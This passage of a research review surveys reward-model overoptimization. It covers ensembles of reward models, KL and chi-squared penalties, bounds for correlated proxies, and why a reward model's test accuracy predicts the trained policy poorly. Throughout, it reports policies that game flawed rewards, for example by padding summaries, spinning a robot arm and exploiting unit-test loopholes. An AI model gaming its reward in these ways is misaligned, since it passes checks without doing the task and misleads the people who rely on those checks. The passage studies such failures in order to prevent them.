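In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested the shared-parent explanation directly. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The versions differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of text. The researchers then fine-tuned each version five times on each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different parents with ensembles whose members shared a parent and differed only in their fine-tuning seed.

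On ordinary test pairs, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For example, the largest models agreed with human judgements of Reddit summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models with different parents each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Two models with the same parent were more likely to both overrate the chosen response. These differences between models didn't show up in the test scores, but they mattered once a policy was optimized.

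The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the best-of-n response above one from the fine-tuned starting policy on the Reddit task.

| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Average of five, same parent | 87.3% |
| Average of five, different parents | 90.0% |

Using reward models with different parent models raised the ensemble's benefit from 2.0 to 4.7 percentage points. The pattern was similar in RLHF. The score from the larger reward model often fell during optimization against a single reward model, and in many cases against an ensemble with a shared parent model. With different parent models, it fell only when the reward models were the smallest size. However, evaluation with PaLM 2, which had not been trained on the same preference data, showed more overoptimization than evaluation with the larger reward model.

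How the scores were combined mattered less than in Coste and colleagues' experiments. Averaging was usually the best method or close to it, and taking the lowest score was generally worse than the alternatives. Taking the lowest score also raises a technical problem, because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. If one model's scores for a prompt are all shifted down by 10, that model will nearly always give the lowest score, and the ensemble will behave like that model alone. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

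Even reward models fine-tuned from different pretrained models shared some errors. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses had a certain list format. After RLHF, roughly 50% of responses had that format when the policy was trained with the ensemble or with any of three of the five individual reward models. On the Reddit task, summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the original post. On a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, because making fewer claims reduces the chance of error. Ensembles helped only slightly on that task because every model rewarded the same simple strategy.

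Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it for responses far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. A policy that moves far enough can produce such responses, and if all the scores are too high, no rule for combining them will reveal the error.

This also helps explain why Coste and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. Their labels came from a gold reward model, with some reversed at random in the noisy version. The reversals made the proxies disagree more from the start, which increased the penalty for disagreement, and the ensemble's advantage grew. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences, which contain consistent tendencies, such as a slight preference for longer summaries. Every reward model can learn such a tendency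 from the labels, whichever pretrained model it started from.

For caution, the gridworld finding *replicated in altered form*. Using five reward models removed the failures in the two-room gridworld, but in language models ensembles usually reduce overoptimization without eliminating it. Separate pretraining makes an ensemble more effective, as Gleave and Irving's conjecture implies, but it is expensive and can't correct a bias in the labels. Researchers have still *not properly tested* whether separate pretraining would also make disagreement a better guide for choosing questions. Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 of their pretrained models, so others could repeat Gleave and Irving's experiment without redoing the pretraining.

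## Keeping the trained policy close to its starting point

Ensembles try to identify responses that the reward models can't judge reliably. A cheaper precaution is to keep the policy near its behaviour before training, which was at least sensible. RLHF usually does this by subtracting the KL penalty, whose strength is set by β, from the reward model's score. The policy that maximizes the average penalized score is

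$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to write two responses, and one scores 1 point higher. If the penalty weight β is 0.5, the ideal policy writes the higher-scoring response 7.4 times as often as the other. If β is 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000. The ideal policy never writes a response that the reference policy never writes, but it can favor one that the reference policy writes very rarely. With β at 0.1, a response that starts out a million times less likely than another becomes equally likely once its score is 1.4 points higher. The penalty therefore protects against small errors in the reward model better than against large ones.

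Most agents on the early control benchmarks started from random weights, so penalizing distance from the starting policy would only have kept them close to random behaviour. Control researchers used KL penalties for other purposes. Some penalized distance from the previous version of the policy, which keeps each update small but does not limit the total change. Others penalized distance from a policy that chooses all actions equally often.

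### Melodies and chatbots

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to a pretrained model in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained a small recurrent network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for following rules of music theory such as staying in key. They used a fixed copy of the original network as the reference policy.

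When the network trained on the rules alone, the fixed copy of the original network assigned the notes it chose an average log-probability of −3.65, or a probability of about 0.026. That is about 1 in 38, and there were 38 possible actions, so the notes were essentially random by the original network's standards. The penalized versions stayed closer to real songs and still learned most of the rules. The share of notes in overly repetitive passages fell from 63% to almost zero. Listeners preferred the penalized melodies to those of the pretrained network, but the listening test did not include the unpenalized version.

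People did compare both kinds of training in a later chatbot experiment. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) rewarded a dialogue model for asking questions and for signs that users were enjoying the conversation, such as cheerful replies and laughter. The model learned from about 14,000 recorded exchanges and could not try out new responses during training.

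Without a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, the model asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, which produced phrases like "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, it wrote plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful. Crowd workers rated the models on five qualities, for a total of up to 35 points. A model trained with a standard learning algorithm scored 11.9 without the penalty and 14.0 with it, but the penalized models were rated no higher in quality than the pretrained model.

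### The penalty as early stopping

A policy trained without a penalty also does little damage if training stops soon enough. Gao and colleagues tested whether the penalty has any benefit beyond that of early stopping. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size, using several penalty strengths, and plotted the gold score against the KL divergence.

At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same whatever the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle closer to its starting point, much as stopping early would have done. But the penalty did raise the proxy score at a given distance, so developers who looked only at that score would have concluded that the penalty had improved the policy.

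Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits how far the policy moves from its own recent versions, so their runs without a KL penalty were still partly restrained. They could not explain why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. Even if the result holds generally, a penalty may still be convenient, because developers don't have to stop training at the right moment.

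### A guarantee for correlated proxies

Designers usually choose a proxy reward with ordinary behaviour in mind. When people drive, for example, higher average speeds go together with shorter commutes. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their definition of reward hacking on this observation. They call a proxy correlated if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive across the states and actions that a base policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

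Under this definition, a reward that was unrelated to the task from the start can't be hacked. A policy whose true reward has passed its peak but is still higher than the base policy's isn't hacking either. The definition also covers learned rewards. If a reward model's mean squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most 20% of the variance in true reward, $r$ is at least 0.8.

The correlation gives a lower bound on the change in true reward. Let $G$ be the gain in proxy reward over the base policy. Measuring both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy,

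$$\text{gain in true reward} \geq \frac{1}{r}\left(G - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far the trained policy's occupancy measure has moved from the base policy's. It takes the ratio of the trained policy's frequency to the base policy's for each state-action pair, averages this ratio over the trained policy's visits, and subtracts 1. If the trained policy keeps a fifth of the base policy's behaviour and does it five times as often, every ratio is 5 and $\chi^2$ is 4.

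Suppose $r$ is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 2 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the guaranteed gain in true reward is (2 − 0.6 × 2) / 0.8, or 1 standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 16, the bound is −0.5, so the policy may be worse than the one it started from. The bound reaches zero at a divergence of about 11. A divergence of 1 would guarantee a gain of 1.75, but no policy can reach a proxy gain of 2 at that divergence. The proofs also imply that the proxy gain can't exceed the square root of $\chi^2$, so a proxy gain of 2 requires a divergence of at least 4.

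Maximizing the bound is equivalent to maximizing proxy reward minus a penalty of $\sigma\sqrt{1 - r^2}\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. A better proxy therefore needs a weaker penalty. The bound applies only if the trained policy does nothing that the base policy never does. Laidlaw and colleagues construct problems in which some policy beats the base policy on both the proxy and true rewards, yet the bound never rises above zero. In such cases, the penalty that prevents reward hacking may also prevent improvement.

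### Small changes in action, large changes in outcome

The KL penalty in RLHF compares the probabilities that two policies give to each action. In a task with many steps, similar probabilities can lead to very different situations. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance per step of leaving a safe state and can't return once it leaves. It stays there for 100 steps on average. If training raises the chance to 2%, the average falls to 50 steps. The KL divergence between the old and new action probabilities is 0.004 nats per step, so a penalty on actions is very small even though the time in the safe state has halved.

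The diabetes simulator has the same problem. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks similar to the base policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any penalty in a very broad class based on action probabilities, there is a task where a policy improves the penalized proxy reward but lowers true reward.

They therefore penalize differences in the occupancy measure, which includes the states a policy reaches. These differences cannot be calculated directly in a large environment, so they train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the trained policy's states and actions from the base policy's. They use its output to estimate how much more often the trained policy visits each state-action pair than the base policy does, and subtract a corresponding penalty from the reward.

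They also replace KL with chi-squared divergence, which penalizes extreme changes more. If an action becomes 100 times as likely, it contributes log 100, or 4.6, to the KL average but 99 to the chi-squared average.

### Results in the simulators

To test these penalties, Laidlaw and colleagues first had to create reasonable base policies for the trained policies to stay close to. They used three simulators from Pan and colleagues' study of flawed rewards. The traffic base policy imitated a standard model of human driving, the diabetes one a conventional insulin controller, and the epidemic one a mixture of hand-written and real government strategies. For the tomato gridworld, they trained a policy on the true reward and made 10% of its actions random. In the diabetes task, they reversed the roles Pan and colleagues had given the rewards, making treatment cost the proxy and the patient's health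 the true reward.

The table shows each method's median true reward over five runs, with the penalty strength that worked best for that method. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Epidemic | Diabetes | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Trained on proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
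| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL penalty on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse seen in unpenalized training. In the epidemic and diabetes simulators, policies trained with penalties on actions performed about as well as they had at the start. Penalties on both states and actions did better in all four environments, although only slightly in traffic. In diabetes, the best of these achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the epidemic, the best achieved 11%, or 21% with a variant that penalized only differences in the states visited. That variant was less reliable in traffic, where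 its chi-squared version barely beat the base policy.

The comparison makes all the penalties look better than they would in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose each strength using the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have. In traffic, the best method scored −1.15 at its best strength but −54.35 with a penalty a quarter as strong, almost as bad as with no penalty.

### One prompt, one response

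In ordinary RLHF, a policy's responses don't affect which prompts it receives. The occupancy measure, or how often a prompt and response occur together, is the prompt's frequency times the probability of the response. The prompt's frequency is the same for any two policies, so it cancels in the ratio of their occupancy measures. A penalty on the occupancy measure is therefore the same as a penalty on actions.

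Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the two KL penalties are still equal when every token is treated as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial text. The largest advantage seen in the simulators therefore can't appear in this setting, which leaves only the question of whether chi-squared works better than KL.

The test used a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, a 70-million-parameter proxy, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model to stand in for the true reward. The starting policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The best KL penalty raised it to 16.81, and the best chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94.

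Chi-squared had a clearer advantage in reliability. Every chi-squared strength from 0.0008 to 0.08, a hundredfold range, gave a median above the starting policy, while KL did so at only two of the nine strengths tested. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the chi-squared policies won 52–54% of comparisons against the starting policy across the five runs. The range for KL was 12–54% because one run had exploited the proxy.

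These gains are small, and the larger reward model is an imperfect stand-in, since Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could exploit it too. They also compared the penalties with full training runs, not with runs stopped early, so their results don't contradict those of Gao and colleagues.

The protective effect of the penalty *replicated*, although it was found first in sequence models and then in simulators, the reverse of the order for most of the other findings. The advantage of penalizing the occupancy measure is *not properly tested* in language models. A fair test would need an agent that uses tools or talks to a user over many turns, so that its actions change what it encounters next.

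### Training against the worst possible true reward

Many different true rewards have the same correlation with a given proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out which of them would be worst for a particular policy, then train the policy to do as well as possible under that reward. Their guarantee, in the same units as before, is

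$$\text{gain in true reward} \geq rG - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2}.$$

The new formula penalizes only the divergence beyond what was needed to earn the proxy reward. In the earlier example, with $r$ at 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 and a divergence of 4, it guarantees a gain of 1.6 standard deviations instead of 1. At a divergence of 16, the new and old bounds are almost equal, at −0.48 and −0.5.

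Liu and colleagues tested their method in the same four simulators and in RLHF. It did better than the occupancy penalty under the worst-case reward and remained competitive under the true reward. The first result is unsurprising because the method optimizes worst-case reward. They also chose $r$ by worst-case reward, which is practical because developers don't need to know the true reward.

Their more useful finding may be that the original method updated its discriminator too few times. The discriminator therefore underestimated how unusual some behaviour was, and the policy still visited states that the base policy never reached. Training the discriminator more thoroughly reduced these visits and improved the original method's worst-case performance. Part of the shortfall in the earlier results may therefore come from poor estimates of the occupancy measure rather than from the penalty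 itself.

### Dropping the penalty for verifiable rewards

Since 2025, many developers have trained reasoning models without a KL penalty. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits it on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, the recipe scored 50% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 47% for DeepSeek's R1-Zero method, which used the same base model and twice as many training steps. But *DAPO* also changed several other parts of the algorithm, and it reports the gain from each of those but not from removing the penalty.

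*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gives a different reason for dropping the KL penalty. The penalty is meant to keep a policy where its reward model is accurate, but a program that checks answers against known solutions is equally accurate everywhere. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference policy. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the change separately and got its best results with no KL penalty of any kind.

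The penalty may still help a model that has already learned to reason. *ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, kept it for a 1.5-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on reasoning examples, and argued that the case for removing it applies mainly to base models. The researchers periodically replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the trained one, so the penalty limited drift within each stage without tying the model to its original starting point.

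The bound from Laidlaw and colleagues supports dropping the penalty when the check is perfect, because the required strength falls to zero when $r$ is 1. An answer key for mathematics problems may be close to perfect. Unit tests with loopholes can look just as good on the starting policy's programs, because those programs rarely exploit the loopholes. But the tests become a poor proxy once training makes the exploits common, as happened in Beigi and colleagues' experiment.

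## Whether a reward model's test accuracy predicts the trained policy

Developers usually judge a reward model by its test accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the preferred option the higher score. They can measure this without training a policy. On control benchmarks, however, some reward models ranked almost every held-out pair correctly, yet policies trained on them failed at the task.

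### Accurate reward models and failed robots

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied three simulated robot tasks: touching a target with a two-jointed arm (Reacher), bringing a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth (Feeding), and scratching a spot on a patient's arm (Itch Scratching).

For each task, the researchers took a policy that already did well, randomized anywhere from none to all of its actions, and recorded 324 episodes of varying quality. A simulated judge compared all 52,326 pairs of episodes. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, froze it, and used it to train a new policy for a million steps. They measured the reward model's accuracy on 1,770 comparisons of 60 other episodes. The success rates are averages over three runs.

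| Task | Test accuracy of the reward model | Success when trained on the reward model | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the reward model gave the failed policy a higher total reward than the policy trained on the true reward (45.0 against 3.4 in Reacher). Training had therefore found behaviour that the reward model overrated, and the reinforcement learning algorithm was not the cause of the failure. More data did not reliably help. In Reacher, going from 780 to 52,326 comparisons raised test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, but true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

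The trained Reacher arm folded up and spun instead of reaching for the target. Its true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the reward model also received the joints' angles and speeds. In the recorded episodes, speed was weakly correlated with reward, so the reward model learned a small bonus for speed. This bonus rarely changed how two recorded episodes ranked, because none included very fast spinning. The trained policy could spin much faster, and it gained far more predicted reward from the bonus than it lost by missing the target. Performance improved drastically when the researchers removed the irrelevant inputs.

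That remedy did not work for Feeding, where the reward model misused a relevant input. In nearly all the recorded episodes, the robot approached the patient from the front, so the reward model learned to reward movement in one direction instead of closeness to the mouth. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. In Itch Scratching, policies kept failing despite more data, larger reward models and the removal of irrelevant inputs. They improved only when Tien and colleagues added an input that directly showed whether the robot had scratched the spot.

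Two kinds of imperfect simulated judge produced reward models with test accuracy at least as high as those from a perfect judge, but much worse policies. One judge sometimes erred on close pairs, and the other skipped pairs of poor episodes. The researchers also used a discriminator to penalize the policy for leaving the training data, much as Laidlaw and colleagues later did. Performance got even worse because the policy exploited the discriminator too.

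HalfCheetah was an exception. With 7,140 or more comparisons, the reward model scored the good policy about as high as the policy trained on it, or higher. The true reward in that task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received as an input, so the model had fewer ways to be wrong.

### Response length in language models

Length can mislead a language reward model in the same way that joint speed misled the one in Reacher. Suppose a reward model's score is the quality of a response plus 0.01 points per word. In a typical test pair, the better response leads by 1 point in quality and is 40 words shorter. The length bonus reduces its lead to 0.6, so the reward model still ranks the pair correctly. During training, a policy can add 500 words of padding and gain 5 points, which may be more than it could gain by improving the content. If the test set has few padded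 responses, accuracy will stay high.

A longer answer may contain more useful information, so people's comparisons can teach a reward model to value length in general. This effect is well known in RLHF. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) lists a bias towards long responses among the problems that call for better reward models, citing *A Long Way to Go* (2023). The doubling in summary length that Eisenstein and colleagues saw is one example.

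Developers still guard against this bias. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, uses the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B in its RLHF stage. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) ranked that model sixth for accuracy among more than 100, yet the recipe adds a penalty that grows linearly with answer length. In the example above, a penalty of 0.01 points per word would cancel the bonus exactly, and a larger one would favour answers that are too short. A length penalty also corrects only a bias developers have already noticed.

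### Comparing reward functions without training a policy

A reward model's test accuracy depends only on which option it scores higher. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure that uses the scores themselves. The Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) calculates a distance between a learned reward function and the true one.

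The difficulty is that two reward functions can look different and still make the same behaviour best. Doubling every reward has no effect on which policy is best, and neither does adding

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to each step, where $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after the step, $\Phi$ gives each state an arbitrary number and $\gamma$ is the discount on future reward. Over a long episode, these terms cancel except for one that depends on the starting state, which the policy can't change. EPIC first cancels all such terms by adjusting each reward for the average rewards available from $s$ and $s'$. It then takes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted functions over a chosen sample of steps:

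$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent functions, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits how much true reward a policy can lose by optimizing the learned function, if the sample covers the steps that the best policies take.

One test of the prediction used PointMaze, a MuJoCo task in which a point has to move around a wall to reach a goal. A reward function learned from comparisons had a distance of 0.06 from the true reward, and policies trained on it had an average return of −5.6, close to the −5.2 from training on the true reward. Two reward functions inferred from demonstrations had distances of 0.40 and 0.89, and policies trained on them had returns of −27 and −31. Distances measured in this maze also separated good reward functions from bad ones in a second maze with the wall in a different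 place.

EPIC failed when the sample left out the steps that mattered. The reward function Mirage was designed to match the true one except near a single spot, which it rewards more than the goal. A random policy rarely reaches that spot, so on steps taken by such a policy, Mirage's distance from the true reward was only 0.02. The function learned from comparisons had a larger distance of 0.07 on the same steps, but policies trained on Mirage had a return of −30. Mirage's distance rose to 0.40 when the sample mixed random and expert behaviour.

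Tien and colleagues found the same weakness in Feeding. On the data used to train the reward models, the model trained on noisy labels had a smaller EPIC distance from the true reward than the one trained on perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165). On the states that policies visited during reinforcement learning, its distance was larger (0.164 against 0.130). EPIC did correctly indicate a problem with a reward model that could not observe the food. That model's distance on the training data was 0.68, against 0.17 for one that could, and the robot trained with it reached the mouth but spilled the food.

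### Accuracy and policies in language models

Lambert and Calandra describe the gap between accuracy and policy performance as "objective mismatch", a term from model-based control. In that field, an agent learns to predict how its environment will respond to its actions, then uses the predictions to choose actions. The most accurate model does not necessarily lead to the best performance. In RLHF, developers optimize the reward model for agreement with held-out comparisons and the policy for the reward model's score, then judge the result by other tests. Lambert and Calandra argue that nobody has established that success at one stage leads to success at the next.

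Their paper makes an argument and reports no experiment of its own. According to the paper, language reward models usually reach at most 60–75% accuracy, far below the accuracies in the robot tasks. Language-model researchers have therefore mostly asked whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy, rather than whether a nearly perfect one can fail.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, concluded that moderately accurate reward models produce the best policies. They trained three sizes of the language model T5 to answer factual questions. The reward models' accuracies ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. For each quality, the best policy came from a reward model in the middle of the range.

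This is weak evidence for a paradox. Three other reward models scored the final policies, and their accuracies of 70%, 78% and 71% were hardly better than those of the best reward models being tested. Chen and colleagues also picked the best result from many combinations of reward model and training length. Because the scores are so unreliable, the best result may come from the middle of the accuracy range partly by chance, since more of the candidates are there.

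Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured the relationship more systematically in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model served as the gold model with the other nine as proxies, which made 90 pairs. For each pair, they divided the gain in gold score from optimizing against the proxy by the gain from optimizing against the gold model itself.

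Accuracy on RewardBench had a Pearson correlation with this result of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO without a KL penalty, so it explained about 57% and 41% of the variation. That is far from negligible, although Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak. The 90 pairs are not independent, because they reuse the same ten reward models. Some proxies with similar accuracy led to very different results. Under strong optimization, the gold score hardly fell with one gold model but fell for nearly every proxy with another.

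Changing how the reward models were tested improved the predictions only slightly. Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation for PPO from 0.64 to between 0.66 and 0.69 for most measures, including the Pearson correlation between proxy and gold scores, which resembles the last step of EPIC. Testing the reward models on responses from the model that would later be optimized did not consistently improve the predictions.

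### Reward models that barely separate responses

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are for the responses a policy tends to write. Suppose a policy writes responses A, B and C to a prompt equally often, and A is the best and C the worst. One reward model scores them 0.01, 0 and −0.01, and another scores them 1, 0 and −1. Both use a scale from −1 to 1, but the first gives its extreme scores only to responses that this policy almost never writes. Both rank all three pairs correctly, so their accuracy is 100%.

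The variance of the three scores is 0.67 for the second reward model and 10,000 times smaller for the first. In the simplest form of policy gradient, each step changes a response's logit (the number from which the policy computes its probability) by the product of the learning rate, the response's probability, and the difference between its reward and the average reward. With a learning rate of 1, one step on the second reward model raises the probability of A from 33.3% to 44.8%. One step on the first raises it to 33.4%, and reaching 44.8% takes about 100 steps.

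A KL penalty would also change the final policy. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy writes A only 1.1 times as often as B under the first reward model, but almost always writes A under the second. Best-of-n would choose A in both cases because it uses only the reward model's ranking.

Razin and colleagues proved that, as the reward variance shrinks, the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3, however accurate the reward model is. They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using a larger reward model as the true reward and six proxies. Five proxies were trained on different mixtures of responses from the policy and from other models. The sixth was the true reward modified to keep the same rankings but bring the scores closer together.

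After one pass over the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the proxy's scores and −0.28 with the proxy's accuracy on the policy's responses. A simple average of variance and accuracy, measured on both kinds of response, had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. They note that accuracy is not always negatively correlated with the gain.

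A reward model with high variance still needs to be accurate. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most but not the true reward, because the model was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed from policy to policy. High variance mainly speeds up training, and with longer training on an imperfect proxy, true reward levelled off sooner and could fall. The theory may also explain part of what Chen and colleagues saw, since their best reward models gave more variable scores than their most accurate ones for two of the three qualities.

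### Benchmark scores, best-of-n and PPO

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-n results, using 113 reward models, the largest number in any of these studies. On most of the benchmark's questions, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. For the best-of-n test, an 8-billion-parameter model called Tulu 3 SFT wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, programming, knowledge and other skills, and each reward model chose one response per prompt. The benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average score of the chosen responses.

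They then trained the same Tulu model with PPO on 17 reward models. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 across nine tests. The table shows six of the 17 reward models. The last two columns use different sets of tests, so scores can only be compared within a column.

| Starting model and data for the reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Instruct, Skywork and Tulu data | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
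| Tulu SFT, Skywork and Tulu data | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu SFT, Skywork data only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu SFT, Tulu data, one pass | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu SFT, Tulu data, three passes | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu SFT, reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

In the published scores for all 17 reward models, the correlation between the benchmark and the PPO result is about 0.72. Without the three worst models, which scored 42 or less, it is about −0.72. The benchmark identifies very bad reward models but is misleading for choosing among the others.

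The negative correlation comes from differences in the reward models' starting models and training prompts. Nine reward models started from a Tulu model and trained on prompts like those used in PPO. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, yet their policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The other five started from a Llama model or trained only on prompts unlike those used in PPO. They scored 65.6 to 72.9 on the benchmark, but their policies were worse, scoring 54.5 to 58.5.

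The reason is unclear. The Llama-based reward models did best at choosing among the Tulu model's own responses in best-of-n, so they could evidently rank what the policy wrote at the start of training. They may have scored those responses too close together, as in Razin and colleagues' theory, or made larger errors once PPO had changed the policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own model instead of using that reward model directly.

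Accuracy on other benchmarks can also be a poor predictor of the trained policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and RLHF results among top reward models. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that, across 17 reward models, accuracy on a multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the trained policies. Accuracy on the paper's own cultural benchmark explained more than 60%, so a more relevant test can predict much better. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes weighting each ranking error by how much harm it does in training. This usually improved the prediction, but the correlation could still be weak.

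The closest parallel to the failed robots is in *R-Align* (2026), which compares two language models used as judges in RLHF. The judges had similar accuracy on three benchmarks, and the reward rose steadily in training with either one. The policy trained with one judge kept improving on tests of general knowledge, science, programming and following instructions, while the other policy's average score collapsed.

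In both control benchmarks and language models, reward models that did well on held-out comparisons trained poor policies. Accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n sampling fairly well, probably because the policy itself never changes. It is less clear whether the poor policies have the same causes in both settings. When Tien and colleagues removed an irrelevant input, the robot improved. Nobody can delete length or tone from a text in the same way, so the equivalent experiment would have to vary these features in the training comparisons.

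## Benchmarks on which wrong rewards still work

An accurate reward model can train a poor policy, and on some benchmarks a meaningless reward produces a good one. A reward-learning method tested on such a benchmark can look successful even if it has learned nothing about the task.

### Episode endings as a hidden reward

Christiano and colleagues removed the rule that ends a hopper episode when the robot falls, because with that rule even a meaningless reward can teach the task. Suppose an agent earns 1 point at every step, whatever it does. If it falls after 100 steps, it collects 100 points, and if it stays up for the full 1,000 steps, it collects 1,000. The agent will learn to balance, although the reward contains no information about balancing. A constant reward of −1 would teach it to fall as soon as possible.

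Christiano and colleagues also hid the endings of Atari games from the agent. The games still restarted as usual, but the agent received no signal when it lost a life or a game ended, so it experienced one continuous game. In every game except Pong, the simulated judges counted an ending as a penalty.

### Recordings that already show the task

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and can't try anything new. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), Shin, Dragan and Brown wanted to test reward learning in this setting with D4RL, a standard collection of recordings. They first checked whether the tasks needed a reward at all. In 17 tasks, they replaced every recorded reward with zero, or with the average reward in the dataset, and trained new policies. An earlier version, *Offline Preference-Based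 Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), had already reported that these policies often did as well as those trained on the true reward.

The table shows seven of the tasks. "Random" recordings come from an untrained policy, "medium" ones from a partly trained policy and "expert" ones from a well-trained policy. Scores are averages over three runs and are comparable only within a row.

| Task and recordings | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy |
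|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Hopper, expert | 572 | 617 | 428 | 18 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 11 | −49 | −48 | −286 |
| Medium maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |
| Traffic merge, random | 160 | 85 | 86 | 117 |

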